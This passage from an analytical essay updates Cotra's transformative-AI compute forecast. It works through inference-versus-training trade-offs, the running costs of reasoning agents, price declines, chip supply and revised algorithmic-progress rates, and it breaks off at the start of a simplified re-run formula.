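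The usual starting point is a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* summarises. For game-playing programs that search through possible moves, 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace 1.6 of training compute. For repeated attempts, six orders of magnitude of inference could replace three of training if the attempts were easy to check. If they were hard to check, the trade-off stopped after 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference had replaced one of training. Their rule of thumb was that saving one order of magnitude of training takes somewhat more than one of inference. They had no figure for step-by-step reasoning, which is now the most important technique.

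Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on this work and an earlier study to put r between 0.5 and 1. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, to compare models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. The models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. That makes r about 0.9, which is within Forethought's range.

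That comparison is in tokens, and smaller models use fewer FLOP per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla result implies, the less-trained models needed only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, and r is about 1.5. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and years, so training compute isn't the only difference between them.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on another benchmark, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to gain more on harder benchmarks. Using a single value of r is therefore likely to give inference compute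 too much credit on the difficult, long tasks that matter most for TAI.

The choice of r makes a large difference. With 100 times the baseline inference compute, training compute is multiplied by 10 if r is 0.5 and by 100 if r is 1. A training run of 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would therefore count as 5e27 to 5e28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says that the trade-off often holds over only a few orders of magnitude, so the multiplier also needs an upper limit.

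Token use can also be a misleading measure of progress. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Basing credit on tokens used would give the more efficient model less credit for the same result.

The conversion can also count the benefit of longer thinking twice, because the tenfold compute-equivalent gain for early reasoning models already includes it. A forecast that applies that gain in full needs no separate credit for inference.

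### Keeping two budgets

The third approach keeps training and inference separate and adds them only to compare ways of getting a particular amount of work done:

Total compute = training compute + number of uses × compute per use

Suppose a developer can train either of two models that do the same work equally well. The large model takes 1e27 FLOP to train and 1e16 FLOP for each hour of human work it replaces. The small one takes a tenth as much compute to train and ten times as much to run. Each hour of work counts as one use, and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

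| Hours of work | Equivalent workforce for a year | Total with the large model | Total with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e9 | 500,000 people | 1.0e27 | 2.0e26 |
| 1e10 | 5 million people | 1.1e27 | 1.1e27 |
| 1e11 | 50 million people | 2.0e27 | 1.0e28 |

The small model takes a fifth as much compute as the large one for the smallest workload and five times as much for the largest. So how well inference substitutes for training depends on how much work the AI has to do. Automating AI research, the milestone Cotra moved towards in 2022, might take the equivalent of a few hundred thousand people, and a developer could reach it sooner with a modest training run and long reasoning. Transforming the whole economy takes far more hours of work, which favours the larger training run.

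If the developer can keep adjusting the balance, the best split between training and inference compute depends on the exchange rate between them. Suppose β orders of magnitude of extra training reduce the inference needed for the same performance by α orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α / (α + β). If the rate is one for one, each gets half. In Epoch's example, a developer using 1e21 FLOP for training and 1e23 for inference could use 1e22 for each instead, which cuts the total by a factor of five. At Ruiloba Portilla's token rate of about 1.2 to 1, training would get 55%.

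The rule assumes that the developer can predict demand and can still trade training compute against inference compute. If developers follow it even roughly, total compute is about twice training compute, and counting training alone underestimates the total by only a third of an order of magnitude.

Separate budgets for training and inference compute suit the forecast better than an exchange rate between them. They keep the training total in Cotra's unit and let forecasters check whether the model is affordable to run, which depends on prices and the supply of chips. An exchange rate is more useful for comparing existing models on one kind of task.

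### What long reasoning does to Cotra's formula

Even with the budgets separated, long reasoning could change the training requirement. Cotra estimates P, the parameter count, from ranges that allow at most 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A model that writes thousands of tokens for each second of human work exceeds that limit, so F, the FLOP per subjective second, can rise while P stays the same.

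Suppose F stays at 1e16 but P is only 1e11, about twice the active parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Since the training requirement grows with P^0.8, it falls by a factor of (3e14 / 1e11)^0.8, or about 600. This calculation uses Cotra's constants but doesn't appear in her report.

| | Cotra's medians | Fewer parameters, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| F, in FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1e16 |
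| P, in parameters | 3e14 | 1e11 |
| Tokens per subjective second, at 2 FLOP per parameter | 17 | 50,000 |
| Data points, K × P^0.8 | 6.5e14 | 1.1e12 |
| Training requirement, in FLOP | 6.5e30 × H | 1.1e28 × H |

Smaller cuts to P reduce the requirement much less, by a factor of 15 if P is 1e13 and by a factor of 96 if P is 1e12.

The calculation's most important assumption is that a model with 1e11 parameters could be transformative if it reasoned for long enough. It would have to make good use of 50,000 tokens for every second of human work, or 180 million an hour. Current agents use far fewer. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 400 per second of human work. At that rate, a model with 1e11 parameters would have an F of about 8e13, less than a hundredth of 1e16.

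F may not be constant. AISI says the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to the time a person would take, but its round figures rise faster than that: thousands of tokens for a minute of work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A billion tokens for a 40-hour week is about 7,000 per second, compared with perhaps 20 to 150 for the one-minute task. If tokens per second increase with the length of the task, an F measured on short tasks would be much too low for a research programme.

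The calculation also assumes that the small model could match the large one with the same running compute. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, a model with a smaller training run needs more inference compute to perform as well. Because F also multiplies the training requirement, the saving would shrink from 600-fold to 60-fold if the small model needed an F of 1e17, and to 6-fold if it needed 1e18.

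Some evidence suggests that developers should choose fewer parameters when they plan for heavy inference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared more than 100 small language models with training and inference compute held fixed, so a smaller model could train on more text and make more attempts at each question. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 50% of the time. The best model with the usual balance of parameters and data had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27% of the time.

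This supports a lower P but not a 600-fold saving. The small models did better because they trained on much more data than usual, whereas in Cotra's formula a smaller model needs less data. The researchers also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, and none of their models had more than a billion parameters.

Finally, the formula applies an F of 1e16 to every data point, as if the model reasoned at length throughout training, but in pretraining it just reads text. At 6e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one second, the small model's 1.1e12 data points would take about 6e23 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4's training took hundreds of times that and didn't produce transformative AI, so the low requirement for a small model can't be enough by itself. A realistic figure depends on how much of the training has to involve long reasoning, which nobody knows.

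The closest precedent in Cotra's report is the genome anchor, which combines the same F of 1e16 with only 7.5e8 parameters. It still requires 3e33 FLOP because its horizons range from 1 to 32 years. With the same horizon, a model with 1e11 parameters would need about 50 times as much training compute, so the reasoning case gives a low requirement only if the horizon is short.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything like the genome anchor's model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks. She thought this might require understanding how the genome builds a brain, or inventing something equally efficient. She added that if it were easy to get good results from so few parameters, researchers would already be doing it to save on training. She also had little evidence that standard training could find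 a good model of this kind.

Reasoning models avoid the first difficulty because they run an ordinary network many times. They also weaken the second, since developers now get better results by using the same parameters more. The third remains for very long reasoning, where each attempt gives RL little information. The changes to the first two are a reason to take models with fewer parameters more seriously than Cotra did in 2020, though 1e11 parameters is still over a hundred times the genome anchor's figure.

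An update shouldn't apply the full 600-fold reduction in P on top of a complete shift to short horizons. Moving from the medium band to the short one already lowers the requirement by three and a half orders of magnitude. Cutting P as well would bring the total reduction to more than six orders of magnitude, based largely on the same evidence that reasoning models work. It is safer to keep Cotra's P in the main forecast and run the 15-fold and 600-fold reductions as separate cases.

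## Checking whether reasoning models are cheap to run

An update that keeps inference in a separate budget needs to include a check that somebody can afford it. Cotra's forecast omits this check because she expected a trained model to be cheap to run. "Cheap" could mean cheap compared with training the model, cheap compared with paying a person, or cheap enough for wide use on existing chips. Long reasoning affects each of these standards differently, and a current model can meet one and fail another.

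### Compared with training

For a language model trained mostly by pretraining, it is simple to compare the compute used for training with the compute used to run the model. Each token takes three times as many FLOP in pretraining as in running the model, so the pretraining compute would generate three times as many tokens as the model was pretrained on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, so the same compute would generate 99 trillion. One copy generating 100 tokens a second would take about 31,000 years to produce that many.

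OpenAI and xAI don't disclose parameter counts, so the table uses an assumed 1e11 active parameters for their models, about twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's count. The training totals for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are estimates from outside the companies.

The amount of work those tokens represent depends on the task. The last two columns count a 2,000-hour working year as 3 billion tokens, based on the rate in AISI's simulated cyberattack, and as 50 billion, based on AISI's round figure of a billion tokens a week.

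| Model | Training FLOP | Tokens from the same compute | Years of one copy at 100 tokens a second | Working years at the cyberattack's rate | Working years at a billion tokens a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7e24 | 9.9e13 | 31,000 | 33,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5 | 5e25 | 2.5e14 | 79,000 | 83,000 | 5,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 2.5e15 | 790,000 | 830,000 | 50,000 |

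These figures are far below the several hundred million copies, each running for a year, that Karnofsky derived from Cotra's report, mostly because he assumed a much larger training run than anyone has yet done. Heavy use of inference widens the gap. For example, if a developer ran a thousand parallel attempts at every task, GPT-5's 79,000 years would shrink to 79.

Ord makes the same point about the first human-level systems. If a developer reaches that level by using 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained the model can handle only 1% as many tasks when it is ready. He notes that this could also be seen as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. Amodei's millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then work at human speed or below.

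The table counts FLOP. A comparison in chip time would be less favourable because chips are used much less efficiently when generating text than in pretraining, as R1-Zero's rollouts showed. A fixed number of chips could therefore provide several times fewer working years than the FLOP count suggests.

Even so, a single task takes a negligible fraction of the compute used in training, and a developer that can afford the training run can afford to run thousands of copies. Cotra's assumption still holds in this sense, but not for a developer's whole business. If roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, and final training runs took a tenth of the rest, as they did in 2024, serving customers took about ten times as much compute as the final training runs.

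### The price of a finished task

Comparing a model with a person requires the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts and the time somebody spends checking the work. Suppose a competent person would charge h for the task, an attempt by the model costs a, checking it costs c, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person steps in whenever the model fails, trying the model first costs a + c + (1 − p) × h on average. That is less than h only if

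a + c < p × h

A model that succeeds half the time is worth trying on a job that a person would do for $400 if the attempt and the check together cost less than $200. This assumes the check catches every failure. The limit is lower if an unnoticed failure would do damage.

The price per token, which developers advertise, is a poor guide to what a reasoning model costs to run. The cost of an attempt is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and reasoning models vary widely in how many they use. A model at half the price per token that writes ten times as many tokens costs five times as much per attempt. Comparing prices per token can also make a model look more expensive than it is. For example, GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth of o4-mini's tokens to reach the same score on FrontierMath.

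### Whether the cost per hour of work is rising

METR's time horizons measure the longest tasks that models can do, without regard to cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the growth in these horizons depended on ever larger spending. He writes that over seven years, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency had also improved greatly, so the effect on cost wasn't obvious.

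He calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need for that task. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, models are becoming less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

Ord couldn't use METR's total bills to check whether the models are cheap to run, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving and often goes well past that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches as spending rises. On logarithmic axes, a constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of one. The line with that slope that just touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost.

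People in METR's data cost about $120 an hour. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their limits, reaching $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The model costs are for attempts that fail half the time.

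The models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag further behind METR's trend over time. In his report on governance, he writes that if the first human-level systems cost more than people, their developer can't immediately earn large profits and spend them on running more copies. For a time, such systems might be available for safety research or demonstrations to policymakers but have little effect on the economy.

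The evidence for rising hourly costs is limited. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord warns that METR seems to have estimated prices for OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, which could make them several times too high. These models also look the most expensive. The chart's horizontal axis shows a spending limit per task. The limit has to be high enough for the hardest tasks that contribute to the horizon, but most tasks finish for less, so dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the price of a typical task.

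Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He distinguishes two reasons why a model might cost more per task. The task may be larger, in which case a person would also have cost more, or the model may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to being more expensive than people, and Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for it.

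He expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then faster past some length. In domains where answers are easy to check, he imagines a long stretch where doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute, which would quadruple the cost per hour of work. A better model keeps costs proportional for longer tasks, so a developer can offer a longer horizon at the same fraction of human cost.

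Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, so they aren't evidence for it. He and Ord largely agree on what to measure, since an hourly cost divided by a wage is a fraction of human cost, but they disagree about whether that fraction has risen or fallen.

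A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. AISI's hacking tests come close to making this comparison, and they support Greenblatt's argument. Models' time horizon kept doubling while AISI held the token limit fixed, so each doubling halved the tokens allowed per hour of human work.

AISI's results with a larger token budget also give Ord some support. Raising the budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million to 3.6 million. Pushing a model towards its limit therefore nearly tripled the cost of an hour's work, even though the models had become more economical at any given budget.

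Even the larger figure, 3.6 million tokens, costs little to generate. For a model with 1e11 active parameters, it takes about 7e17 FLOP. A GPU that delivers 1e14 useful FLOP per second needs two hours, which costs $4 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the model were five times larger and its developer charged three times the hardware cost, having it do an hour of human work would cost $60, half of the human rate in Ord's chart. This calculation is rough, leaves out the extra computation that very long contexts require, and applies to hacking, where an agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded.

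### What research agents cost

AI research is a more useful test, because automating it is Cotra's later milestone. METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person makes more progress on a problem than an agent with the same money.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then started six agents from a record of about 86 seconds and estimated their expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. At roughly $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second.

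GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thinks the contest's maintainers would accept only about 70% of even the best models' contributions. Dividing the total cost by the number of improvements an agent reports would therefore understate the cost of each usable one.

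Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, which would leave $300 to $900 of a $3,000 budget for running the model. This share was high partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to a large set of GPUs, which the agents used wastefully. METR doubts that a more efficient setup would raise the agents' maximum improvement, so making the models cheaper to run probably wouldn't either.

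An agent that beats a person for $1,000 may not be able to do so again for another $1,000. METR compares optimisation to picking apples, where an agent can reach only some of the apples and slows down once it has picked them. Agents can do the easy part of such work cheaply, but people still have to do the rest. METR tested agents working alone, and a person and an agent working together might do better than either would separately.

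OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a leading developer uses agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the list prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending by the average running time gives about $53 per agent-hour, which is probably too low because the heaviest users raise the average time but not the median spending.

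The comparison needs success rates because an agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without help. The table below applies the test a + c < p × h to these estimates, assuming that a person costs $150 an hour, as in METR's study, and that checking takes a sixth of the time the person would have needed for the task. Where OpenAI gives a rate for a band of task lengths, the table uses the middle of the band. Where it gives a rate for a kind of work, with no task length, the table uses an assumed length of three hours.

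| Task | Success rate | Person's price | Most an attempt can cost and still save money | Agent time that buys at $53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $450 | $280 | 5.3 hours |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | $450 | $38 | 43 minutes |
| Any task of 2 to 4 hours, March | 23% | $450 | $29 | 32 minutes |
| Any task of 2 to 4 hours, October | 46% | $450 | $132 | 2.5 hours |
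| Any task of 4 to 8 hours, March | 13% | $900 | Nothing | None |
| Any task of 4 to 8 hours, October | 35% | $900 | $165 | 3.1 hours |

In March, the longer tasks weren't worth delegating at any price, because checking the result cost more than the occasional success saved. By October, an attempt could cost $165 and still be worthwhile. The improvement came from greater reliability rather than cheaper tokens. However, The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so the improvement may partly reflect researchers learning what to delegate. The table also assumes that checking is quick, but some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

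OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without, and each of the six uses $2,400 of AI a day, the agents save money once a researcher costs more than $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 for a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its threshold is presumably lower, but the cost of the agents is clearly not negligible compared with wages.

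A developer might pay a high price to get results sooner. METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment, but if agents can speed up a developer's progress that much, the developer would pay more for them than it would pay people to do the same work.

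Rising spending at OpenAI doesn't settle the dispute between Ord and Greenblatt. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' total use at list prices, and that total rises both when researchers run more agents and when each task costs more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November. They also found that tasks were getting larger. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who set at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now have an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, so much of the growth comes from doing more work.

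Current models are cheap compared with people on tasks that they complete reliably and that people can check quickly. They aren't reliably cheap near the limit of their abilities, where failed attempts and checking can cost more than the tokens. Much of a transformative model's work would initially be near that limit.

### How long a high price lasts

If the first model able to do a job costs more than a person, the date when it becomes economical depends on how fast the price falls. Ruiloba Portilla estimated the rate of decline using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that reached it over time and fitted a trend to the cost. The cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens needed to run the whole index, so it accounts for some models using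 more tokens than others. The median fall was 73-fold a year.

That number is less reliable than it looks. An average that gives more weight to better-fitting trends was a 32,000-fold fall a year. Nearly all of that came from one threshold, where the starting point was o1, which was expensive per token and used many tokens. Without that threshold, the weighted average was 27-fold. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's view. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold.

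The table shows how long a model would take to reach a person's price if it started at 10 or 100 times that price.

| Annual fall in price | From 10 times a person's price | From 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
| 27-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
| 73-fold | 6 months | 13 months |

So high running costs would probably delay the economic effect of the first human-level model by a year or two at most. Ord's period of costly human-level AI could well happen, but would be short unless prices stopped falling so quickly. A delay of that length would matter a good deal to a forecast centred on 2030 but hardly at all to one centred on 2052.

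There are reasons to expect a somewhat longer delay. A small, cheap model can match an older model's benchmark score without matching it on long, messy work, particularly if its developer trained it with such benchmarks in mind. Prices also include profit margins, which competition can cut only once. Watkins (2026) observes in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that the most capable models may stay expensive throughout. Older capabilities become cheap while the newest ones still require more compute, so a buyer who always wants the best model may never see the 73-fold fall.

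### Whether there are enough chips

A low cost per task doesn't mean that enough chips exist to do every task at that cost. If demand exceeds supply, developers raise prices or ration access, and the model does less work than its hardware cost would suggest.

The same GPU as before, delivering 1e14 useful FLOP per second, generates about 500 tokens a second from a model with 1e11 active parameters, or 16 billion tokens a year. If doing one person's work takes 3 billion tokens per working year, the rate in AISI's cyberattack, one GPU does the work of about five people. If it takes a billion tokens a week, one GPU does the work of a third of a person.

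Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours, or 28,000 GPUs running for a year. Used for inference instead, those GPUs could do the work of between 9,000 and 150,000 people. Even 9,000 would be an enormous research staff, but doing the work of a tenth of the American workforce, about 16 million people, would take between 3 million and 50 million GPUs. Making a thousand parallel attempts at each task would raise the upper figure to 50 billion GPUs.

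OpenAI's spending leads to a similar conclusion. At $2,400 a day, agents cost $600,000 per researcher per year, so equipping 2,000 researchers costs $1.2 billion a year at list prices. OpenAI can afford that, since its projected research compute budget for 2025 was $9 billion. Equipping a million workers this way would cost $600 billion a year, three quarters of the roughly $800 billion ceiling Cotra set for a single training run.

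Researchers' use of agents also can't keep growing as fast as it has. Emberson finds that it has been doubling about once a month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year, while OpenAI's total computing capacity only a little more than quadrupled in 2025. Models that need less compute can absorb some of the growth in use, but beyond a certain point, running more agents for researchers leaves fewer chips for customers or training.

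Chip supply is therefore unlikely to stop a leading developer from automating its own research if its models are capable enough. But it could easily delay a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the whole economy, because that would require AI to do a large share of the world's work. A limit on the number of model copies that available chips can run is therefore necessary in an update that keeps Cotra's original definition of TAI, but mostly unnecessary in one that uses her later milestone.

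## Re-running the forecast with corrected inputs

An update should correct the growth rates first, because an error in a growth rate has a larger effect every year, while counting RL and inference may shift the forecast by about an order of magnitude. The update should track effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. With 2020 as the base year, effective compute equals 2020-algorithm FLOP.

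### Expected and measured growth

According to Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical compute with a 3.0-fold annual improvement in algorithms.

The single expected rate simplifies Cotra's forecast. Rose Hadshar, who compared the forecast's inputs with other people's predictions, quotes Cotra as expecting spending on the largest training run to double every six months until 2025 and every two years after that. With Cotra's trends for prices and algorithms included, effective compute would grow about 7-fold a year before 2025 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. The average up to the mid-2030s is roughly 3.5-fold a year, so Alexander's figure is a fair approximation for that period.

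Cotra's forecast of physical compute was close. She predicted a run of 4e26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5e26 by Epoch AI's estimate. But she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, which reduces it by a factor of 4 in five years, while a 3.0-fold annual improvement reduces it by a factor of 243.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

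The halving time in the image-classifier study is equivalent to 1.7-fold progress a year, which Cotra lowered to between 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold. That adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so most of the error came from the evidence Cotra started with.

The study covered only six models. Alexander points out that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it. Later research found that measured progress can differ by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and frontier AI is a hard one. Cotra's other evidence suggested similarly slow rates. The time to solve a standard set of linear programming problems had halved every 13 months, and an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

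Direct evidence on language models came later, in Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper found faster algorithmic progress than in other kinds of software, though this progress had contributed less to performance gains than the growth in compute. The training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is the source of the 3.0-fold rate.

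### The update of Davidson's model

Alexander also cites a forecast of 2030 from John Crox, who updated Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff in 2025. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement but reached a median of 2043 instead of 2053. Davidson allowed for higher spending on the largest run and for AI speeding up its own development. His model also let developers automate work sooner by running their AI models with enormous amounts of compute.

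Crox replaced the 2.5-fold annual growth in effective compute in Davidson's model with about 12-fold growth, based on Epoch AI's data. This moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040, the date in the model's interactive version, to late 2034.

The rest of the shift came from lowering the compute requirement for full automation, which Alexander doesn't mention. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and represented about 1e27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so Crox put the requirement at 2e32 FLOP, down from 1e36. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and considered scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

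The 2030 date therefore depends on both better growth rates than Davidson's forecast used and a requirement almost four orders of magnitude lower. That requirement comes from a judgement about how much research AI could already do, not from a biological anchor. It is also measured relative to 2022 algorithms. In Cotra's unit it would be about 2e33, assuming 3-fold algorithmic progress a year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that updated compute models give about 2030 instead of 2040. It cites Crox, so it isn't independent confirmation. A newer model from the AI Futures team also sets its compute requirement without biology. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts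 have moved slightly earlier.

### Whether the measured rates hold up

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, faster than Alexander's 3.6-fold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5-fold.

However, 5-fold annual growth is too fast for a forecast that starts from GPT-3. Five years at that rate takes GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP to 9e26, nearly twice Grok 4's total, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020. Annual growth of 3.6-fold gives only 1.8e26. Reaching Grok 4's total requires 4.4-fold annual growth.

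The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which implies 10-fold to 30-fold growth in effective compute if physical compute grows 5-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls 10-fold growth in effective compute a conservative estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. On that scale, models trained with the same compute gain about 0.297 units a year, and multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. A year of improvement is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. For models with the best algorithms at each point in time, the estimate is 9-fold a year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

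Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess includes post-training, which the 3-fold estimate leaves out. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes that 10-fold progress would mean a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. Better training data could explain part of that improvement.

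*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. They can do this partly by training a small model on a larger one's output, which doesn't help anyone build the first model to reach a new level of capability. An update to Cotra's forecast needs the rate of progress at the frontier, so the catch-up rate is probably too high.

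At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that core learning algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, apart from the switch to well-tuned transformers. It tests this account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. It splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the improvements in algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year.

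### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing data and parameters.

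In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. If gains grow with compute like this, measured algorithmic progress continues for as long as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. This may be another reason the image-classifier study found such a low rate of progress. The study measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, which falls every year, so it never tested algorithms at the scales where they help most.

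Effective compute, as Cotra and Davidson use it, does not account for this effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual model as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Its extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. When A exceeds T, capability rises with the square of training compute.

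This matters most if growth in compute slows. Suppose the whole 3.0-fold annual improvement in algorithms came from scaling up runs by 3.6-fold a year. If growth in physical compute fell to 2-fold a year, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.8-fold, and effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, as in the slower forecast, even with no change in the quality of research.

That is an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at no more than 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated to 1e23. Ho also points out that AI improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

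### A simplified re-run

Start with GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate. The number of years needed to reach a requirement is

years = log(requirement / 3e23) / log(annual growth)

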